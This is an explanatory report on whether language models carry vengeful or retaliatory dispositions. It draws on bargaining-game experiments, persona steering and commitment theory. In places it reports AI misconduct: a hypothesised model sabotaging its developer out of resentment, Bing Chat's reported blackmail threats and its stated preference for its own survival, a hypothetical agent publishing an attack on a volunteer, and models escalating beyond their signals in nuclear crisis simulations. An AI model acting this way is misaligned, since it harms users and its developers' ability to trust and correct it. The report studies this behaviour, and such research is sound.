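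Marks and colleagues also predict that if a model represents the Assistant as deserving moral consideration but being mistreated, for instance by being forced into menial work, it may make the character resentful. The Assistant might then sabotage its developer out of revenge. This could happen whether or not the system has any experiences. Training the Assistant to deny that it deserves consideration might not help, because the model could infer that the character is hiding what it believes. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

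If a model improvises its character in each conversation, its temper in one may predict little about its temper in the next. If post-training has fixed a default character, its traits should occur together. For example, a model that stays patient with rude users should also tend to forgive a defector and accept a poor offer. Researchers could test this by checking whether the three behaviours correlate across many models.

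### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if the Assistant character explains most of what a chatbot does, the model might have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. A vengeful shoggoth could retaliate while the Assistant stayed polite, but on the operating-system view, revenge can come only from a vengeful character.

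An intermediate possibility is that the model has learned when to switch characters. The original example concerns lying, but the idea also applies to retaliation. Suppose a model plays a friendly partner who never retaliates, but when the other player defects, it switches to a hard trader who defects against everybody. Neither character is vengeful, but the switch would look exactly like a grudge to the other player.

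One experiment suggests that a trained preference can spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice, promising to set a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads or to ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with the sides of the coin swapped, it generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. The base model gave the two sides about equal chances.

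The Assistant didn't control the coin toss, so this preference affects more than the words the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the preference belongs to the model or the character. The model may have adopted the preference itself, or the Assistant's traits may affect how it writes other characters. It may also have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant wants.

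A similar test could be used for revenge. In the unfinished message, a user could describe a game in which another player has cheated the Assistant, then toss a coin to decide whether the cheat loses his winnings, with no gain to anyone if he does. If a post-trained model favoured the side of the coin that punishes the cheat, and its base model didn't, that would show that the preference extends beyond the Assistant's own moves. The test would also need a version in which the cheat had wronged a stranger, because a model might favour that side only because it tends to write stories in which cheats lose.

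### When a character is stable enough to count

A critic could accept all of this and still say that a persona held across contexts is a disposition in every sense that matters. A character who rejects low offers in every conversation has a stable tendency to reject them, whatever produces it, and people who use a chatbot interact only with the character.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds* supports part of this argument with an example about two people.

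In that 2026 paper on human-AI conversations, Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays a bard in a game of make-believe. To predict what Callum will say next, Roberta has to reason about what the bard believes and wants, because Callum is speaking in character. Someone bargaining with a chatbot has to reason about the character it is playing, much as Roberta does.

Developers also try to make the character stable. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes post-training that builds traits, values and manner into a model's weights, so that the model keeps the same basic persona in every conversation. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one matters less once the model can act. A model that sends real money to the wrong account while playing a thief causes a real loss.

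The main objection is that personas are easy to replace. In Bose's study, one sentence in a prompt made gpt-oss-120B switch from always agreeing to a costly request to almost never agreeing, whereas a hot-tempered person doesn't become calm because a stranger tells him he is someone else. One reply is that people also change with their roles. For example, a judge who punishes strictly at work may overlook every offence at home.

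How stable a tendency is for someone dealing with the model depends largely on whether they can change its character. Suppose a model refuses an offer of $2 out of $10 in 95 of 100 ordinary conversations, but never refuses when its prompt describes a trader. The company that writes the prompt can switch the tendency off, while another player, who can't edit the prompt, faces a responder that nearly always refuses. Whether the tendency could deter that player is a separate question, but researchers can measure how easily a prompt changes it.

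### Playing a ruthless character

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues measured this with the Ultimatum Game in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (2025). They collected more than 400,000 decisions from 17 open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and compared them with the decisions of 4,166 people from an earlier study.

Proposers chose between splitting €40 evenly and keeping €32, which left €8 for the responder. Responders decided whether to accept the €8. Each prompt described the model's personality at one of five levels of the "Dark Factor", a measure of how far someone pursues their own benefit at other people's expense. The table shows the averages across models for three of the levels.

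| Level | Personality in the prompt | Offered an even split | Accepted €8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts fairness and cooperation first | 91% | 69% |
| 3 | Balances self-interest with the interests of others | 42% | 92% |
| 5 | Ruthless, may enjoy other people's suffering | 17% | 75% |

Among people, even splits fell from 90% at the lowest level to 34% at the highest, a drop of 56 percentage points. The models' rate fell by about 74 points, about a third more.

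The comparison makes a steep decline more likely in the models, though. People filled in a questionnaire and weren't told to act out their scores, whereas the models were told to show how someone with these traits would typically react. The proposer's prompt also included a sample answer in which a low score led to an even split. In addition, a person in the top group may not be as extreme as the character in the level 5 prompt. The result shows that models can play a selfish proposer on request, but it provides little evidence of how selfish they are without such a request.

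Responders refused the €8 in 31% of cases at level 1, 8% at level 3 and 25% at level 5. A fair-minded responder might refuse because the split is unfair, and a ruthless one because he feels entitled to more or enjoys the proposer's loss. The level 3 character, whose prompt mentions maximising his own utility, usually accepted.

These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Five models accepted every time at every level. Five others refused more than half the time even at level 1, and Qwen 2.5 began to do so at level 4. For Qwen 2.5, at least, refusing seems to be associated more with a selfish character than with a fair one.

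Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models fail to reproduce how people punish. But they report in their results that more selfish people accepted the €8 less often, and in their discussion that such people accepted it more often. Because of this contradiction, the size of the difference is easier to use than its direction. Acceptance among people changed by 76 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels of selfishness, compared with a net change of under 7 points among the models.

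The same description also produced different behaviour in different models. Across all conditions, Gemma 3 1B offered an even split about 2% of the time, while Dolphin 3 and Llama 3.2 did so 86% of the time. Those two and a small DeepSeek model still chose the even split more than half the time at level 5. So the behaviour depends on the model as well as the prompt. But a small model may keep offering even splits because it follows the personality instructions poorly, rather than because it has a sense of fairness.

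The version without a personality doesn't show how often these models refuse a low offer when they play no assigned character. Its instructions were to consider only their payoff and the chance of acceptance, and the responder's prompt, as printed in the appendix, contains a question about which division to propose.

### How firmly do models hold to an even split?

The dictator-game experiments of Cook and colleagues give a better idea of how well a default persists when a model is given a new character. They told the models to answer as each of 60 fictional people from a dataset that NVIDIA built to match the US population. One was Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. For most models, they collected about 25,000 answers.

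In six of the seven models, including OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral Small 3.2, persona explained less than 6% of the variation in gifts. It changed the stated reasons more than the amount given. When Mistral Small 3.1 answered as Kathleen, an accountant, it gave 45% and cited her professional respect for balance. The exception was Gemma 3, where persona explained about two-thirds of the variation. Gemma 3 gave nothing without a persona, and when it played characters, those with a background in business, education or science tended to give less than others.

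This seems to conflict with the Heidelberg result, where a few sentences about personality moved the average by 74 points. The results probably differ because Kayla's description doesn't say how she divides money, while the level 5 description practically does. Most of these models kept their usual split by default when the new character's description left the matter open, and models gave it up when the description called for something else.

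Changing the models' role without changing their personality had a larger effect. Cook and colleagues asked the models to advise "Player A", to take part directly, or to assume the role of Player A in a game described from outside. The table gives the gifts estimated from their regressions for prompts that didn't ask for a reason.

| Model | Advising Player A | Taking part directly | Assuming the role of Player A |
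|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 14B | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OLMo 2 and Phi 4 gave about half in every version. Llama 4 Scout gave about half as a player but advised somebody else to give almost nothing. Similarly, in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 offered far more when playing for itself than it recommended to a person. The difference may be sensible, since an adviser's job is to serve the client, but it still means that the amount Scout chooses depends on whose money it is dividing.

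Cook and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity. They compared the activity produced by pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a "rationally optimizing" agent or a "fair and equitable" one. From the difference they got a control vector, a direction in which to steer the models. Steering towards self-interest moved gifts in the dictator game towards zero, and steering towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 shared equally when steered strongly enough towards fairness.

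The vector came from prompts about currency trading, so it captured something that carried over to a different description of the problem. In the trading version, where the models already kept nearly everything, it changed the answers only slightly, apparently because the wording of the problem limited its effect. None of these experiments let a model refuse an offer or punish anyone, so they show how firmly models stick to sharing but provide no evidence about retaliation.

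### A direction for forgiveness

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) looked for a similar direction for forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B, defining forgiveness as giving second chances and restoring trust, as opposed to holding grudges. They used the method they had developed for altruism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas, and Qwen answered each one under five instructions to show forgiveness and five to show its opposite. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the two answers clearly differed.

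They then recorded Qwen's internal activity at the 20th of its 28 layers, averaged over each answer. If P is the activity for an answer that shows the trait and N the activity for its opposite, the direction is

x = average of (P − N)

To steer the model, they replaced its activity *a* at that layer with

a + βx

A positive β pushes the model towards the trait and a negative β pushes it away.

Steering Qwen toward altruism raised the amount it gave away in the dictator game from $15 of $100 to as much as $55 at β = 3. Its explanations also used "kind" more often and "utility" less often. Steering it away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects, and beyond β = −2 it raised some offers. Selfishness may therefore not be simply the opposite of altruism inside the model.

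The results for forgiveness were different. The researchers tested it in situations such as a Trust Game after a betrayal, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game with costly punishment. With positive steering, GPT-4.1 mini rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving in every game, but Qwen's choices became less forgiving in the Trust Game, the punishment game and a game about choosing partners. In the Trust Game, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and mention what it could gain by investing.

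How the vector was made may explain this. The average of P − N captures everything that differs between the two sets of answers, including tone. The answers were written advice about dilemmas, so the direction may mostly represent how forgiving people talk. Talk of forgiveness also draws attention to the wrong being forgiven, and a small transfer is a natural first step towards someone who has betrayed you. Whether $30 is unforgiving is partly a matter of judgement, but it is less than the model sent before.

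This result makes it harder to infer a model's disposition from its persona. If steering had selected a forgiving character, in Marks and colleagues' sense, its words and choices should have changed together. Marks and colleagues might reply that a model with 7 billion parameters is too weak to play the character consistently. Sun and Zhang tested only this model, and they used GPT-4.1 mini both to select the training answers and to judge the results, so a larger model and human judges might produce different results.

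They also made separate vectors for what the model expects of others. Steering with these had a larger effect on Qwen's predictions of whether another player would share or forgive than steering with the vectors for its own behaviour. Such vectors could help researchers distinguish grudges from caution, by steering a model to expect forgiveness and cooperation from the other player and checking whether it still defects after a betrayal. If it does, caution about another defection is probably not the reason.

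### Bing Chat's threats

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell how much of a hostile reply comes from the model. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 to its search engine Bing. Shanahan and colleagues cite reports that the chatbot threatened a user with blackmail, declared its love for a user and expressed existential distress. One of its replies included the line "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which the programmer Simon Willison used as the title of his blog post about the chatbot.

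That sentence has the form of tit-for-tat, combining a promise of peace with a threat of retaliation. In the same conversation, the chatbot reportedly told the user, Marvin von Hagen, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The chatbot produced only words, though, and a chatbot loses nothing by making a threat.

Shanahan and colleagues explain the replies as role-play. Rejected lovers and machines that turn on people to save themselves are familiar from novels and films, and a model can continue such a story when a conversation begins to resemble one. The hidden prompt sets the starting character, but users may change it unintentionally with their messages. Post-training doesn't necessarily prevent such replies, since Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments in which some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

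A transcript can't separate these causes because it shows one conversation under one prompt. Researchers would need to replay the conversation with the same model and a different hidden prompt, then with the same prompt and a different model. They could also rewrite the user's provocations as neutral questions. If the threats disappeared only after that rewrite, the provocations would have been necessary to produce them, though another model might have ignored the provocations.

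The same comparisons would help with agents that can act on their own. For example, a coding agent might publish an attack on a volunteer who rejected its contribution to a software project. Its operator may have given it a persona file, a description of its character that it reads before each task. If the agent published an attack in 40 of 100 reruns with a file that included the instruction never to back down, but in only 1 of 100 with a neutral file, the first file would be mostly responsible. If two models were given the same neutral file and one published 30 attacks while the other published none, the difference would come from the models.

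The operator's messages would matter as much as the persona file. The operator may have asked for the attack, approved a draft or just left the agent running, and rerunning the agent from the persona file alone would not show which. Investigators would need the full log, including anything the operator wrote between the rejection and the attack.

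## Would an inherited disposition work as a commitment?

A model that refuses bad offers only because it is playing a proud character can still get better offers that way, as long as the other player expects the refusals. Economists developed the theory behind this long before language models existed, to explain how people can gain from threats that would hurt them to carry out.

### From burnt bridges to anger

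Thomas Schelling brought commitment into game theory in 1956 with "An Essay on Bargaining". He described a paradox, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A general who burns the bridges behind his army can't retreat, so an enemy who knows this may retreat instead, even though the general's army is no stronger. In *Why do people keep their promises?*, del Corral explains that commitment in Schelling's sense works by changing what other players expect.

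A strong emotion might commit a player to a course of action without an outside constraint such as a contract or a burnt bridge. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the example of a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer and storms out. The buyer would expect a calm seller to accept the offer eventually, but he may pay more if he believes the angry seller would rather lose the sale.

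The economist Jack Hirshleifer applied the idea to emotions in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), a later paper of his, separated lasting goodwill or ill will towards particular people from "passions", which respond to what somebody has just done. Vengefulness, as this report uses the word, is a passion in his sense. In his account, such a passion can survive competition with self-interested players only if it brings its owner more material payoff, not just satisfaction.

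Robert Frank developed the theory further in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's view that guilt stops people from cheating even when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they would gain nothing. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Frank's example of a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into his wheat. A lawsuit would cost the farmer more than the wheat is worth, so the neighbour needn't fear one unless the farmer has a temper and might sue anyway.

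*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* takes up Frank's idea and argues that morality evolved to help people commit to otherwise irrational behaviour. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) defends a narrower version, in which emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate if the others will, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Theorists call a player who carries out a threat whatever the consequences a committed type. The responder from the first section, whose dislike of being behind is *a* = 1, isn't quite one. Suppose she is offered 20 out of 100 and must pay a fee of *f* to refuse. By the earlier formula, accepting is worth −40 to her. Refusing is worth −2*f*, because she loses *f* and ends up *f* behind the proposer. She therefore refuses only if the fee is below 20, while a committed type would pay any fee.

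### How likely must a refusal be?

A threat can deter without being certain. Suppose a proposer has 100 to divide and is choosing between offering 50, which the responder will surely accept, and offering 20, which she will reject with probability *q*. The fair offer leaves him with 50. The low one leaves him with 80 if she accepts and nothing if she doesn't, or 80(1 − q) on average. If he cares only about his average payoff, he prefers the fair offer when

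80(1 − q) < 50

which means that *q* must be above 37.5%. For a low offer of *x*, the threshold is (50 − x)/(100 − x). That gives about 44% for an offer of 10 and 17% for an offer of 40, so a proposer needs less fear of rejection to give up a small advantage than a large one.

Here *q* is the proposer's belief. If he can't tell responders apart and thinks 38 in 100 are committed types, he should offer all of them 50, and the other 62 benefit from a threat they would never carry out.

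The models that Ferraz and colleagues tested faced almost exactly this choice, because €8 out of €40 is also 20%. Responders with the fairest personality refused that offer 31% of the time on average. A proposer who knew only that average would expect about €22 (0.69 × €32) from the low offer and €20 from the even split, so he should make the low offer. But five of the 17 models refused more than half the time with that personality, so the threat of refusal would give him reason to split evenly if he knew he faced one of them.

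Commitment can also leave the responder worse off. Suppose proposers offer a committed responder 50 if they recognise her commitment, which happens with probability *r*, and otherwise offer 20, which she rejects. She earns 50*r* on average, while a responder who accepts everything earns 20, so commitment pays only if *r* is above 40%.

Hirshleifer found a similar limit, although in his model it is the emotional player who has to recognise a selfish opponent. If she can't do so often enough, she does worse than self-interested players. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002) adds errors in behaviour and observation to a simple game and finds two possible long-run outcomes. In one, vengeful and non-vengeful players both survive and gain from dealing with each other. In the other, only the non-vengeful survive and those gains disappear.

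A model that picked up vengefulness from human text has not been through such a competition. It could be vengeful in a setting where nobody recognises this, and so lose money without deterring anyone.

### Four tests

According to Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment*, a commitment must be observable and irreversible. These two requirements and the definition of a committed type suggest four tests for a model's disposition.

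For the disposition to work as a commitment, the model must carry out its threat even after the threat has failed. Llama 3.3 70B did this when it rejected actual offers of up to about 30% of the sum. The repeated games provide weaker evidence, because models that withheld contributions in a final round also earned more by doing so.

An inherited disposition works as a commitment only if the model still acts on it as the cost rises. Three of the four models that Wu and colleagues tested as observers were less sensitive to the cost of punishment than people were, as a committed player would be. But Gemma 3 27B and R1-Distill 32B lowered the minimum shares they stated they would accept to 3% and 4% when the sum reached $10,000.

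To work as a commitment, an inherited disposition must also withstand argument, reframing and new instructions. The evidence is least favourable on this requirement. One sentence about personality reversed gpt-oss-120B's answers to a costly request, and GPT-4 stopped punishing the other player for past moves once the prompt mentioned that the player could make mistakes.

Finally, others must be able to foresee that the model will act on its disposition. Models differ so much that a proposer who knows only that the responder is an AI can predict very little about its behavior. Also, five of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested didn't raise their offers when the other player could refuse.

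If a proposer can argue a model out of refusing low offers, its disposition to refuse works as a commitment only against proposers who don't argue. Suppose the model refuses an offer of 20 out of 100 in 60% of trials, but in only 30% when the proposer adds that any rational player would accept. Without the argument, offering 20 earns the proposer 32 on average, so he should offer 50 if the model accepts even splits. With the argument, offering 20 earns him 56 on average, which is more than he would keep from an even split. Researchers could measure this effect by sending the same offers with and without a persuasive paragraph, and then with a message that tries to give the model a new character.

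### Words and deeds in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested whether models do what they announce. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each of the 329 turns, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended and an action, which could differ from the signal. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000 that the models didn't see.

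Actions matched signals about 70% of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they signaled in 72% to 75% of cases, and Gemini did in 50%. Opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 highly credible about half the time and Gemini only 21% of the time, which seems to reflect this difference.

A mismatch can mean that a model backed down or that it went further than announced, and only backing down is a failure to carry out a threat. Payne separates the two for Claude:

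| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude's more aggressive actions mostly exceeded its signals. In one case it signalled nuclear posturing (175) and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike (850). But the rows sort turns by what Claude did, so they don't show how often it carried out its strongest threats. If it had signalled a nuclear attack and then done something mild, that turn would appear in the top row. To measure how often Claude backed down, Payne would have to sort the same turns by signal.

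GPT-5.2's record was harder to interpret. In a game against Gemini, it spent most of the crisis signalling more escalation than it carried out. On turn 18 it signalled 350 and chose 80. On turn 19 it signalled 725, a large nuclear campaign, and chose it. An accident that Payne had built into the simulation then raised the attack to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing the gap between what GPT-5.2 signalled and what it did. That reasoning was sensible, but GPT-5.2's past behaviour was a poor guide to what it would do when time was running out.

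Credibility didn't necessarily help, either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly signaled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents treated its signals as credible and escalated, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models.

Payne's signals aren't threats in Schelling's sense because they don't have the form "if you do this, I will do that". Both sides also decided independently each turn, so an opponent apparently had no chance to give way between a signal and the accompanying action. The leaders had assigned personalities, one of them described as unpredictable, which may explain some of the mismatches between signals and actions.

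Threatening behaviour rarely worked in these games. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signalling as well as the use of weapons. The few successes involved models that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing, so its opponent had little to gain from even a perfectly believable threat.

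### Announcing a threat first

The Ultimatum Game would allow a cleaner test of whether models keep their threats. A model playing the responder could send a message such as "I will reject anything under 40" before the offer. Researchers would then offer 20 and count how often the model rejects it, with and without the message.

In people, communicating a threat may itself change behaviour. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which threats do this through beliefs and emotions, sometimes strongly, in settings where standard analysis predicts no effect.

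A simpler reason a language model might become more likely to refuse is that the threat becomes part of the text it continues. In the earlier trading-log example, the model gave the proud villager a weight of 0.1 and the trader 0.9, and refused a low offer 13.5% of the time. Suppose the villager would make such a threat 60% of the time and the trader 10%. After the threat, the villager's weight rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 0.4. Since the villager refuses low offers 90% of the time and the trader 5%, the chance of refusal becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%, which is just enough to deter an offer of 20.

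If traders often bluff, a threat is weaker evidence that the trader will refuse. If a trader who would not refuse has a 30% chance of making the same threat, the threat raises the chance of refusal only to about 20%. The experiment should therefore include a condition in which the researchers write the threat into the record themselves. If that raised refusals as much as a threat the model chose to make, the wording in the record would probably explain the effect, and there would be no need to assume that the model had already resolved to refuse.

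### Will anyone believe it?

People can use an angry face to make a doubtful threat more convincing. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment, first published as *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, in which proposers divided one dollar after seeing a written demand and a short video of the responder, played by an actress. When she demanded 70%, they offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference, presumably because they already believed her.

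A chatbot can write an angry message as easily as a polite one, and its wording may have little to do with what it does next. Proposers would have to rely on the chatbot's record or on their beliefs about machines.

Some of those beliefs are about what a machine ought to do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it would be to reject each offer from 0 to 10 out of 10. One group rated rejections by a person, and another rated rejections by a model acting on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by picking the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what they thought other people would say.

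Niszczota and Antoniou predicted that people would find rejection by a model less appropriate than rejection by a person, because people tend to see machines as tools rather than as enforcers of norms. They found no significant difference overall (p = 0.17). For offers of 0 and 2, participants rated the model's rejections about 0.1 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, but neither difference was significant after correcting for testing 11 offers. A larger study of these low offers would be useful, because they are where a threat to reject matters most.

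A third group rated a person's rejections of offers made by a model. They found these rejections more appropriate overall than rejections of a person's offers, but the difference came from offers above half. For low offers, the ratings did not clearly differ between model and human proposers.

A proposer may think that a model would be right to refuse 20 out of 100 and still believe there is only a 10% chance that it will. Offering 20 then earns him 72 on average (90% of 80), so he does it. To measure expectations rather than approval, researchers could pay people for accurate predictions of how often a given model refuses, then have the same people make it offers.

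### Can a role bind anyone?

A persona can bind a model for a whole interaction if the other player can't edit the prompt. For example, a company's hidden prompt might tell its model to refuse any offer under 40. If the model reliably obeys and the company leaves the prompt alone, this commitment may be firmer than a person's resolve, because no one from the company is there to reconsider when a low offer arrives.

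But whoever writes the prompt can change it, and the proposer won't see the change. Once an offer of 20 arrives, the company can take 20 or get nothing. If it cares only about money, it will rewrite the prompt to accept the offer. A proposer who foresees this will offer 20, by the same backward induction that undermined the empty threat in the first section.

The company may not need to edit anything if it can quietly run the model several times on the same offer. If the model refuses in 60% of runs, the chance that it accepts at least once in four runs is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

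A persona would be a stronger commitment if the company couldn't change it. For example, an independent marketplace could publish the prompt, run the model itself and allow one answer per offer. The commitment would then be observable and, for that deal, irreversible. A threshold trained into the model's weights would take longer to undo than one set in a prompt, but the company could still switch to another model.

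A proposer who has a copy of the model and its prompt can also rehearse his offer in private, which he can't do with a person. If the model refuses 45 of 100 trial offers of 20, he can estimate its true refusal rate at roughly 35% to 55%, which leaves him unsure whether offering 20 would earn him more than offering 50. After 400 trials with the same refusal rate, the range narrows to about 40% to 50%, and he should offer 50. Rehearsal can therefore make a real disposition to refuse more credible. But he can also use the trials to look for wording that makes the model accept a low offer, and if he finds it, the threat of refusal no longer deters him.

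Even a credible threat may lose its value when proposers can choose whom they deal with. The proposer in the Ultimatum Game has only one responder, but a proposer in a market might find two agents selling the same service, one that insists on 50 out of 100 and one that accepts 20. He will choose the one that accepts 20 and keep 80, and the company whose agent insists on 50 will get nothing unless its competitors' agents also insist on 50.
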